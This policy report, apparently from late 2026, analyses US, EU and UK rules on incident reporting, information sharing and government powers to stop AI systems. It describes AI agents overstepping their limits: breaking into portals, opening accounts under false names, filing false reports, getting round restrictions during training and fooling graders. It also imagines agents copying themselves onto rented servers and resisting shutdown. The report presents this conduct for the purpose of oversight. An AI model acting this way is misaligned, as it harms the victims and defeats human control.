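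However, the law protects the act of sharing information, not the incident being reported. If a developer tells CISA that its agent entered somebody's portal, the portal's owner may still sue over the break-in. The U.S. Code also stops states from using shared information to regulate a company's "lawful activity", but a break-in may not be lawful. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) says that in November 2026 GAO, the auditor that reviewed the SolarWinds response, reported experts' concern that uncertainty about liability makes organisations reluctant to share information about AI tools.

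### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress originally gave the law a ten-year term. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to CISA guidance cited by Bureaucracy Times. Congress then extended the law to 30 September. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a further extension moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

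At the end of November, Congress had not agreed on what would follow. Another temporary funding act seemed inevitable, and the White House suggested one that could run until 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Such an act could extend the sharing law again, as the last one did, but would not do so automatically.

The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would renew the law until 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, committee chairman Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he first wants a ban on government pressure on social media companies to restrict speech.

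People disagree about how much damage the lapses did. BISI's *Expiry of the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Law (CISA)* repeated an estimate that failing to renew the law could cut information sharing by 80%. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call a year after the first lapse that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

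Daniel's account is one person's impression, but it describes what happened, while the 80% figure was a forecast. However, his members already had agreements and were used to working together. A wholesaler or a small cloud provider that has never shared information is more like the newcomers he worries about.

The lapses also cannot explain why victims of the known AI agent incidents of 2026 learned about them so late. The first incident was in April, and the law was in force from February until after the last of the summer's incidents. Companies had the law's protection but still took weeks or months to find the incidents or tell the victims.

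### Is an agent's misbehaviour a "cyber threat indicator"?

The 2015 sharing law protects two kinds of information: defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators". A developer that wants to share a record of its own agent's uninstructed behaviour therefore needs to know whether the record is an indicator. The law does not specifically address AI, so the answer depends on general definitions. These appear in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), although the current U.S. Code keeps the main ones in another section. Four questions matter:

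1. **Was there a cybersecurity threat?** This means an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. The definition does not require a human attacker or a bad motive, so the agent's login to the health agency's portal seems to fit.
2. **Does the record describe something on the law's list?** The list includes ways of defeating a security control, the harm done, and other attributes of a threat. It also includes "malicious cyber command and control", which the law defines simply as a method of unauthorised remote access or use, with no mention of malice. The old password and the address of the rented server probably qualify.
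3. **Is the information necessary?** An indicator is only what is "necessary to describe or identify" an item on the list. The time of the login and the agent's commands pass this test. Hundreds of unrelated invoices from the same session probably don't.
4. **Is the purpose to protect a system?** A warning to the portal's owner has that purpose. Sending the record to researchers who want to know why agents overstep their instructions may not.

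The answer differs between the agent's actions in the invented case.

| What the agent did | Is the record probably an indicator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the health agency's portal with an old password | Yes | It got into a system without permission |
| Moved small sums through the bank | Perhaps | The credentials were genuine, but the transfers may have harmed the integrity of the bank's records |
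| Opened a cloud account in a contractor's name | Doubtful | It misled the provider but did not clearly harm the provider's security |
| Reported a disputed delivery as a theft | Probably not | It made a false statement through a form that anyone can use |

The law therefore covers the break-in fairly well but the rest of the agent's behaviour poorly. That is a problem for attribution, because the seven organisations need to see all these actions together to realise they have the same cause. Daniel thinks there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. But he wants Congress to update them, for example to include distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities.

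The law may not protect a developer that warns a foreign victim. It covers sharing with the federal government and with "non-Federal entities", but that term excludes foreign powers. In US law, a foreign power includes any part of a foreign government, and the health agency is part of one. The developer could therefore be protected when it warns a private hospital abroad but not when it warns the health agency. It may still be free to warn the agency without that protection.

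### When a report is compulsory

California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires reports about the most capable general-purpose models, and the accompanying code of practice sets more precise deadlines for companies that have signed it.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Can the recipient pass it on? |
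|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if the danger is imminent | Yes, to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government |
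| RAISE Act | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Its powers appear similar to those in California |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | "Without undue delay" in the Act, and between 2 and 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, under confidentiality rules. Foreign regulators need a confidentiality arrangement |

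These triggers would miss many incidents like those of 2026. The Hugging Face attack is not known to have killed or injured anyone, so a duty to report it in California would probably depend on the deception clause. OpenAI's agents did try to fool a grader, but the clause would apply only if the company concluded that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident with the wholesaler's agent falls far below that threshold.

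The European rules could apply to smaller incidents. If the health agency is in the EU and the agent accessed patients' records, the developer might have to report a breach of data protection law. That would depend on what the agent accessed and how directly its actions led to the breach.

A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't limit how long discovery takes. OpenAI reportedly discovered its agent's access to Australia's Medicare portal 44 to 74 days after it happened. A report could therefore lawfully have arrived as late as 59 to 89 days after the access under a 15-day deadline, or 47 to 77 days after it under a three-day deadline. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after the access.

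A report under these laws also might not reach the victim. California's office can forward a report to the federal government, but SB 53 does not list private victims or foreign governments as recipients. The European AI Office could warn a national authority, which would then have to find and warn the affected organisation.

Victims in the United States will soon have their own reporting duty under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, most larger companies in 16 critical sectors will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have happened, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule, which has been under White House review since 1 October 2026 and will probably take effect in early 2027.

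The rule would help most with serious intrusions that the victim has noticed. The Congressional Research Service contrasts occasional reports to the government under the rule with the continuous exchange in all directions that the 2015 sharing law supports. In the invented case, the cloud providers have nothing to report because they see only a paying customer. Even if the US rule applied to the foreign health agency, one suspicious login might not count as a substantial incident.

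### The ten practices of October 2026

The closest thing to a general duty to warn victims is voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten practices for preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. For example, it recommends that developers limit what agents can access, prepare ways to stop them quickly and hold drills.

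The agencies' definition of a control incident is much broader than the triggers in SB 53. An agent's action can count even if it injures nobody, affects no outsider and involves no hacking. Examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. Most of what the wholesaler's agent did would probably qualify, including the false theft report that the 2015 sharing law barely covers. The practices also cover near-misses, where an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen.

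The definition excludes an agent that follows an attacker's hidden command. This makes sense if the aim is to learn how often agents stray by themselves, and ordinary cybersecurity rules may still apply to the attack. But a developer may have to search a long transcript before it can rule out a hidden command, and if it tells no one until then, the victim has to wait to find out. At level 2, an agent might plant such a command to make its own decision look like somebody else's attack.

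National Law Review summarises the order in which a developer should share information. The developer should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with responders. It should also make any legally required reports, including to CISA and the police. After that, it can voluntarily report to CAISI and the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised.

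This advice fits poorly with the 2015 sharing law. It is harder to justify sharing the agent's reasoning as a cyber threat indicator than sharing a stolen password. CAISSI belongs to the Department of Commerce and the NSA to the Department of Defense. Both departments can receive information under the law, but the strongest protection from lawsuits applies to Homeland Security's channels. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to send the password to CISA and keep the agent's reasoning private, even though that reasoning is what CAISSI most needs to study.

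In TechRadar, an executive at the security firm Mitiga criticised the practices for leaving out the victims. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, but that by his own count there were probably more than 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of those victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the practices were not mainly written for them. Under the practices, a developer should revoke the credentials it controls, but the victim has to find and revoke the rest. Evidence may also disappear, because many companies keep logs for only 90 days and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies.

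His firm sells security services, so it benefits when potential victims think they need more help. The practices also do more for victims than his criticism suggests, since under them developers should notify affected parties and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. His stronger point is that the practices give victims little guidance on what to do next. A town council that learns about a break-in from a developer may not know which accounts to check or what evidence to save.

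### New channels and CISA's capacity

The US Treasury has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to help companies, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies work together to find and fix software vulnerabilities quickly. According to Federal News Network, industry groups warned in July that the initiative would be at risk if the 2015 sharing law expired, and said the administration had made clear that the initiative depends on the law. Gold Eagle could help if an agent exploits the same flaw at many companies, but it would help less with the wholesaler's agent, which used a genuine password.

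The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and other industries already have similar centres, where members exchange warnings. An AI centre could connect the bank's odd payments with the developer's record of the session if both companies joined and were willing to share those records. The plan emphasised threats to US critical infrastructure, so the centre might not include the wholesaler or the foreign health agency.

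On 12 November 2026 President Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents. It also discussed ways for critical infrastructure companies to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. Such standards could eventually fill some of the gaps between state laws, but the meeting created no new duties.

NIST is also working on guidance. Its report on the May workshop, which NIST announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers both attacks on AI systems and harm that the systems cause by themselves. NIST plans to update its general handbook for computer incidents and examine what information organisations need to share about AI, and it wants to start a group where they can exchange lessons. MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines. Workshop participants saw a conflict between keeping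 an agent's prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

Contracts could improve some of this sooner. Participants at the workshop wanted contracts with AI vendors to cover incident notices, evidence and audit rights, according to ExecutiveGov. The wholesaler could ask the developer to promise to warn it within a day if the agent does something unusual. But the health agency has no contract with the developer, and an agent that acts across institutions will often affect other organisations that have no contract with its developer.

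Any government channel also needs people who can read the reports and recognise a pattern. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year, and that NIST now adds explanatory detail to only some of the vulnerabilities it lists. He blamed cuts to staff and funding. The White House has asked Congress for deeper cuts to CISA.

More reporting could make a shortage of staff worse. Suppose that CISA receives 120 reports a day but can examine only 100. After 30 days it has a backlog of

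30 × (120 − 100) = 600 reports,

so a new report waits about six days if staff deal with reports in order. The figures are invented, and staff would presumably examine the most urgent reports first. But an incident spread over seven organisations may arrive as seven reports that all look minor. AI could help to sort them, although officials would then depend on its judgement about which reports belong together.

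### From the developer to a foreign victim

Suppose that in early December 2026 the developer's staff review old sessions and discover that the wholesaler's agent entered the foreign health agency's portal in October. The warning could stop at any of these points:

1. **The developer's security team** has to recognise the login as unauthorised. The password worked, so a busy analyst may take it for part of the agent's job and move on.
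2. **The developer's lawyers** check whether they have to report it. California's trigger does not apply because the login caused no injury or catastrophic risk, and New York's law is not yet in force. European law might require a report to the AI Office if the agency is in the EU. Otherwise, the lawyers may decide that the company can close the file.
3. **The developer's managers** decide whether to warn the agency anyway, as the ten practices advise. They may have only the portal's internet address, and the transcript contains the wholesaler's confidential invoices. Because the agency is part of a foreign government, the 2015 sharing law does not protect a direct warning.
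4. **CISA** is another route. The 2015 sharing law would protect a report to it before the law expires on 11 December, and afterwards only if Congress has extended it. But a single login with no known damage may wait behind more urgent cases.
5. **The foreign country's cyber agency** may hear from CISA. However, the federal duty to share does not extend to foreign governments, so this step depends on cooperation between the two agencies. CISA may also need the developer's permission to pass on confidential details.
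6. **The health agency** finally receives the warning from its own country's cyber agency. Its staff reset the password weeks ago, and if its portal keeps logs for only 30 days, they can no longer see what the agent looked at.

A direct call from the developer would avoid most of these steps and let the health agency ask what the agent had been trying to do. The developer's record includes the payments, the cloud accounts and the false police report, which could show the agency that the login was part of something larger. But the developer's lawyers may remove those details before the call, because the agency does not need them to secure its portal.

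## Who could order an AI system stopped

A developer that finds its agent in a foreign portal can stop it without asking anyone, because the model runs on servers the developer controls. Public authorities have much less direct power. As of December 2026, the United States has no law written for shutting down an AI system, although in June the government used export controls to get two of the most capable models withdrawn. Apart from export controls, officials would have to rely on powers meant for hackers, wars and shortages. These powers have been tested, if at all, only against people, ordinary malware or level 1 AI.

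### What companies can do without a court

Companies get most of their power from contracts. A developer or cloud provider can usually suspend a customer who endangers security or breaks the terms of use, and a bank can hold a payment that looks fraudulent. None of them has to prove a crime or wait for a judge. But each can act only on its own systems, so a bank that stops the payment for a server can't switch the server off. A company that suspends an honest customer may also lose the business or face a claim for damages. In the invented case, the contractor pays the second cloud provider on time, so the provider has little reason to cut him off until somebody explains what his account is doing.

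Frontier developers halted work on their own models several times in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

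Both companies presented the pauses as their own decisions, and each can decide when to resume. The pauses show that developers will accept some delay after a scare. They are weaker evidence that a developer would withdraw a model that hospitals and payroll systems already use, because a pause in training interrupts few customers. Competition can make even a pause difficult. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed in September with a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, but none of them can make the others slow down.

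### Orders to agencies and warrants for computers

CISA has the clearest public power to order a disconnection, but over very few organisations. The U.S. Code defines its binding operational directives as compulsory directions to an agency, meant to protect federal systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat. That definition does not require a human attacker, so an AI agent acting by itself would qualify. These directives and CISA's emergency directives bind only certain federal civilian agencies, according to CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives*.

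These directives can work quickly. On a Wednesday in February 2026, CISA told agencies to list certain Cisco network systems by the end of Thursday and repair them by 5 p.m. on Friday, MeriTalk (2026) reported. However, a CISA official told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch." CISA could therefore make the Department of Agriculture disconnect an agent, but it could only advise the bank, the cloud providers or the developer.

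Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed a judge to issue one warrant for remote access to private computers in many parts of the country. The judge can do this when someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, or when investigators are looking into damaged computers in five or more court districts.

The FBI used such warrants against PlugX, a program that hackers backed by the Chinese government had used to control other people's computers. French police and a security company had found that a certain command made the program delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it did no other damage, then sent it to infected machines in the United States without their owners having to do anything. The FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks under nine warrants, the first from August 2024 and the last expiring in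 January 2025.

To get a similar warrant against an AI agent, the government would need probable cause to believe that a crime has happened. US computer crime law generally requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If the wholesaler's agent broke into a portal and no person wanted it to, it is unclear who, if anyone, committed a crime. Investigators might get a warrant more easily while they can still reasonably suspect a human hacker than after they have established that the agent acted alone.

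### Emergency powers for other threats

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a power to shut down networks. After proclaiming a national emergency, the president can close radio stations. To close facilities for communication by wire, which carry most internet traffic, he has to proclaim a war or threat of war involving the United States. He could close them as soon as he signed an order, though the government would owe the owners fair compensation. The section is still law, but no president is known to have used it to close any part of the internet. It is unclear whether a data centre counts as a wire communication facility, or whether an AI acting by itself could create a threat of war.

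The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) allows the president to block property and transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. In principle, the president could therefore forbid Americans to sell computing power to a foreign company that was hosting a dangerous system. But the act does not allow controls on "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's answers. The act would also be an odd basis for stopping an American company's agent on American servers, since the threat would not come from abroad.

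The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to helping a response than to stopping an AI. It lets the president make companies put government orders first and direct how they distribute scarce materials, services and facilities. The president could use it to get engineers and computing power to the people analysing an attack. He could perhaps also direct computing power away from a dangerous system, but that reading of the act is untested. Unlike Section 706 and IEEPA, which have no expiry date, most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it.

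Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in 2016, assigns federal agencies their roles in responding to cyber incidents. The FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security (now through CISA) helps victims protect their systems, and the intelligence agencies provide analysis. For a serious incident they form a joint group, as they did three days after CISA's first order in the SolarWinds case. The directive doesn't give any of them the power to shut down a private company's servers, and a later president can replace it without asking Congress.

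A president can't fill these gaps simply by calling something an emergency. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so because Congress had not given him any. The same ruling would apply to a president who seized a data centre without a statute authorizing it, although the servers might be off for weeks before a court ordered their return.

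### The order of June 2026

The US government's fastest action against an AI model used none of these powers. According to Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, Amazon told senior officials on a Thursday evening that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. At 5:21 p.m. the next day, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department with instructions to deny every foreign national access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. This included foreigners in the United States and on Anthropic's staff.

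Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so it switched off both models for everyone (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic on the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, Fortune, 2026).

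The order came about a day after Amazon's warning, well within the 48 hours in which Wasil and colleagues had wanted the government to be able to halt a dangerous system. But it is unclear whether there was an emergency. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter did not describe the danger. The company said it had seen the technique used to find only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish evidence that would settle the matter.

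The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Under the export rules, the Commerce Department can inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department often sends such letters about chip sales to China but had never issued one this broad. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China. The order, however, applied to citizens of every country.

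It is harder to say whether someone who uses a model has received an export. The department treats the release of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

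The government could reply that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review counters that people can also reconstruct source code from an ordinary finished program, with much work, yet giving that program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as this kind of export. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the day it arrived, without waiting for a court, so an order based on a doubtful legal theory was enough to cut off hundreds of millions of people from the models. A similar letter would do much less against a company that refused to comply, and nothing against an agent running on servers the company did not control. The June order is good evidence that the US government can stop a level 1 model while its developer hosts it and cooperates.

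### Powers in Brussels and London

The European Commission has a power that was written for AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The word in the law is "request", but a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be

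0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million,

which is more than the $500 million that withdrawing a popular model cost its developer in the earlier example about bonds. The threat would be credible if the Commission was willing to impose the full fine.

The Commission's power is slower than the American letter because a provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. Its request goes to the provider of the model, so if copies of an agent are running on rented servers in Frankfurt, the Commission can't use this power to tell the data centre's owner to turn them off.

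British ministers could order the data centre running an AI system to shut down, but only in a grave emergency. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. These can include disruption to communications, health services, or supplies of money and energy. If existing law is too slow or too weak, the government can make emergency regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including authorising the seizure or destruction of property.

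The limits are also unusually strict. The regulations must be proportionate, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, or after 30 days at most. Ministers did not use these powers even for COVID-19, when Parliament passed a separate law instead. Ministers could probably use the powers against a level 2 system that was disabling banks or hospitals, but not against an agent chasing unpaid invoices.

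### Proposals for a shutdown power

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closest of any US bill to creating a shutdown power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts.

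The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, could then order a company to use that ability. The steps would be:

1. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The secretary orders action in proportion to the incident, up to a complete shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and records, tells users and confirms that it has complied.
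4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. It must keep obeying in the meantime, and if the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
5. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. At the maximum rate, a developer that expected to lose $500 million by withdrawing its model would take 25 days to owe that much in fines, so this threat is weaker than the European one. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene.

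The bill's definition of a covered incident includes the death of at least ten people, $100 million in damage, and any case in which a model hides an action from a monitoring system. An agent that disguised one command during ordinary work might therefore qualify, even though shutting down the model would be disproportionate. The wholesaler's agent is a borderline case because the bill covers systems that pursue goals their developer or operator did not intend, and this agent was pursuing the intended goal by methods nobody had approved.

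The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. The draft text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public about that attack, which may explain the exclusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it.

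Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. The secretary could use this power before any damage was done, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have occurred. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. By 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

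US senators have discussed a proposal under which the government would involve a federal court if it wanted to block an AI model's release. They had not settled how much power the government would have, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan.

A simpler Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in advanced models but let the company decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked for unanimous consent on 16 September, but Rand Paul's objection prevented a quick vote. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because he thought another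 study would only cause delay.

The November elections may help these bills. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump has said that existing powers are adequate, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. If every member voted, Democrats would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including many from Republicans.

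Even before the incidents of 2026, experts expected little from Congress. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 24 US specialists in AI technology and policy, who considered comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. The specialists judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds and became more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them as the survey went on. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising, and they rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest.

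The specialists' answers are of limited use for judging a shutdown power, because Romanosky and colleagues asked how to give developers reasons to prevent a catastrophe, not who should act once one had begun. They also ran the survey in January and February 2025, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face and the June order. The specialists' low opinion of mandatory rules may have changed since then, though the bills' slow progress fits their forecast so far.

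### Two clouds in two countries

Suppose that the wholesaler's agent installs a freely downloadable AI model on its rented servers before the developer switches the agent off. Copies of the agent are still running at two cloud providers, one in the United States and one in Britain, and they continue to chase invoices. Nobody has been hurt and the sums are small.

| Power | Server in the United States | Server in Britain |
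|---|---|---|
| Account holder or cloud provider | Either can stop the server | Either can stop the server, once they know what it is doing |
| CISA directive | No, because the server does not belong to a civilian federal agency | No |
| Remote-access warrant | Perhaps, with probable cause of a crime | No clear authority |
| Section 706 | Only after a proclamation of war or threat of war | No |
| IEEPA | Only in an emergency over a largely foreign threat | Could stop Americans from doing business with the provider |
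| US export controls | Poor fit, because the rules exempt widely available software | Poor fit for the same reason |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if passed | The order would go to a developer that cannot reach the copy | The same |
| European Commission | No | No, because Britain is outside the EU |
| Civil Contingencies Act | No | Only if the agent threatened serious damage |

The American server is easy to stop because the agent rented it with the wholesaler's card. The wholesaler can close the account without a warrant or an emergency. The agent opened the British account in a contractor's name, and the contractor may not know it exists. The quickest solution is probably to call him. If he tells the provider that he never opened the account, the provider can treat it as fraud and suspend it.

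If nobody can find the contractor and the provider refuses to act, the case moves much more slowly. The FBI could ask the British police for help, who could apply for a warrant if they suspected an offence. A US-UK agreement lets investigators in either country request data about serious crimes directly from companies in the other, but it doesn't let them order a server turned off.

Delay matters because the agent can open more accounts. If it opens new accounts at a steady rate, then on average

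open accounts = new accounts per day × days until each one closes.

An agent that opens one account a day will have about two open at any time if closing each takes 48 hours. If closing each takes an hour, the agent will have a server for only one hour a day. Companies with an agreed emergency contact might be able to close an account that quickly, but two police forces and a court almost certainly couldn't. A level 2 agent could also deliberately delay the closure, for example by hiring a lawyer in the contractor's name to threaten the provider with a claim for breach of contract.

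### Too little power or too much

Many people conclude from these laws that important powers are missing. A supporter of the Kill Switch Act, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, said that no law guarantees developers can shut down their most powerful systems. In an April 2026 opinion column in The Progressive, a student complained that companies had to report an AI catastrophe in California but that no government body could do anything about it. The student called for legal authority to be set up in advance, so that nobody would have to wait through weeks of debate in Congress. The June order showed that government was not as powerless as the student claimed, but it also supported the demand for a proper law, because officials had to use export rules that hardly fit the purpose.

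Others find the June order alarming for the opposite reason, because the government forced a company to withdraw its main products through a private letter, with no hearing and no published evidence. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the letter "standardless" and pointed out that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting. According to Just Security, that dispute led some people to suspect that the government had singled Anthropic out. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI will find that hard to refuse just after a rival had to withdraw two models.

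On this view, it is good that no single official can switch off an AI system that millions of people use. Suppose an official approves 90% of justified shutdowns and 10% of unjustified ones. If a second official with the same record must agree, and their errors are independent, only 1% of unjustified shutdowns go ahead, but the share of justified ones that go ahead also falls, from 90% to 81%. Two officials who answer to the same president will often make the same mistake, so a court or a parliament adds more protection than another department.

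A central switch could become dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this objection in its title. If criminals or a hostile state gained control of the switch, they could shut down the AI that hospitals and power companies relied on. A level 2 system might not have to break in, because it could plant evidence against the models defenders were using and persuade a frightened official to turn those models off.

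The objection is strong against a power to withdraw any model for any reason, but weaker against a narrower power, which some critics of the June order want the government to have. According to Rozenshtein, Amodei had written that month that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

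Most of the American proposals would give the government more power over developers, which it had already stopped in June. The gap in the two-cloud case is different. The developer has done everything it can, and the remaining copy is with a company that has no reason to act. A law could let a court order a cloud provider to freeze a particular server for three days and keep a copy of its contents. If the order was a mistake, one customer would lose three days' work. The law would give officials no power over the models everyone else uses.

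## Attribution, shutdown options and cooperation between states

In the two-cloud case, everybody knows that an AI agent is responsible and whose agent it is. A government under a much larger attack might know neither, and would have to decide whether to confront another country or ask it for help. RAND put this choice to officials and analysts in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how four groups dealt with it over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

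### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

Each run lasted two hours. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator played the national security adviser. After an expert briefed them on the crisis, the players discussed options from their fictional staffs and recommended a course of action to the president.

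When the story opens, somebody has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the computers that run water and power supplies. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to consider whether to take military action against the suspected states and whether to shut down digital systems.

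The second half is set a week later, when the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. They are at least level 2, because they run in many copies and can defeat the security of very different industries at once.

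### Three culprits, three responses

Players in every run tried to work out who was responsible, because the responses they preferred were incompatible.

| Suspected culprit | Response that players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
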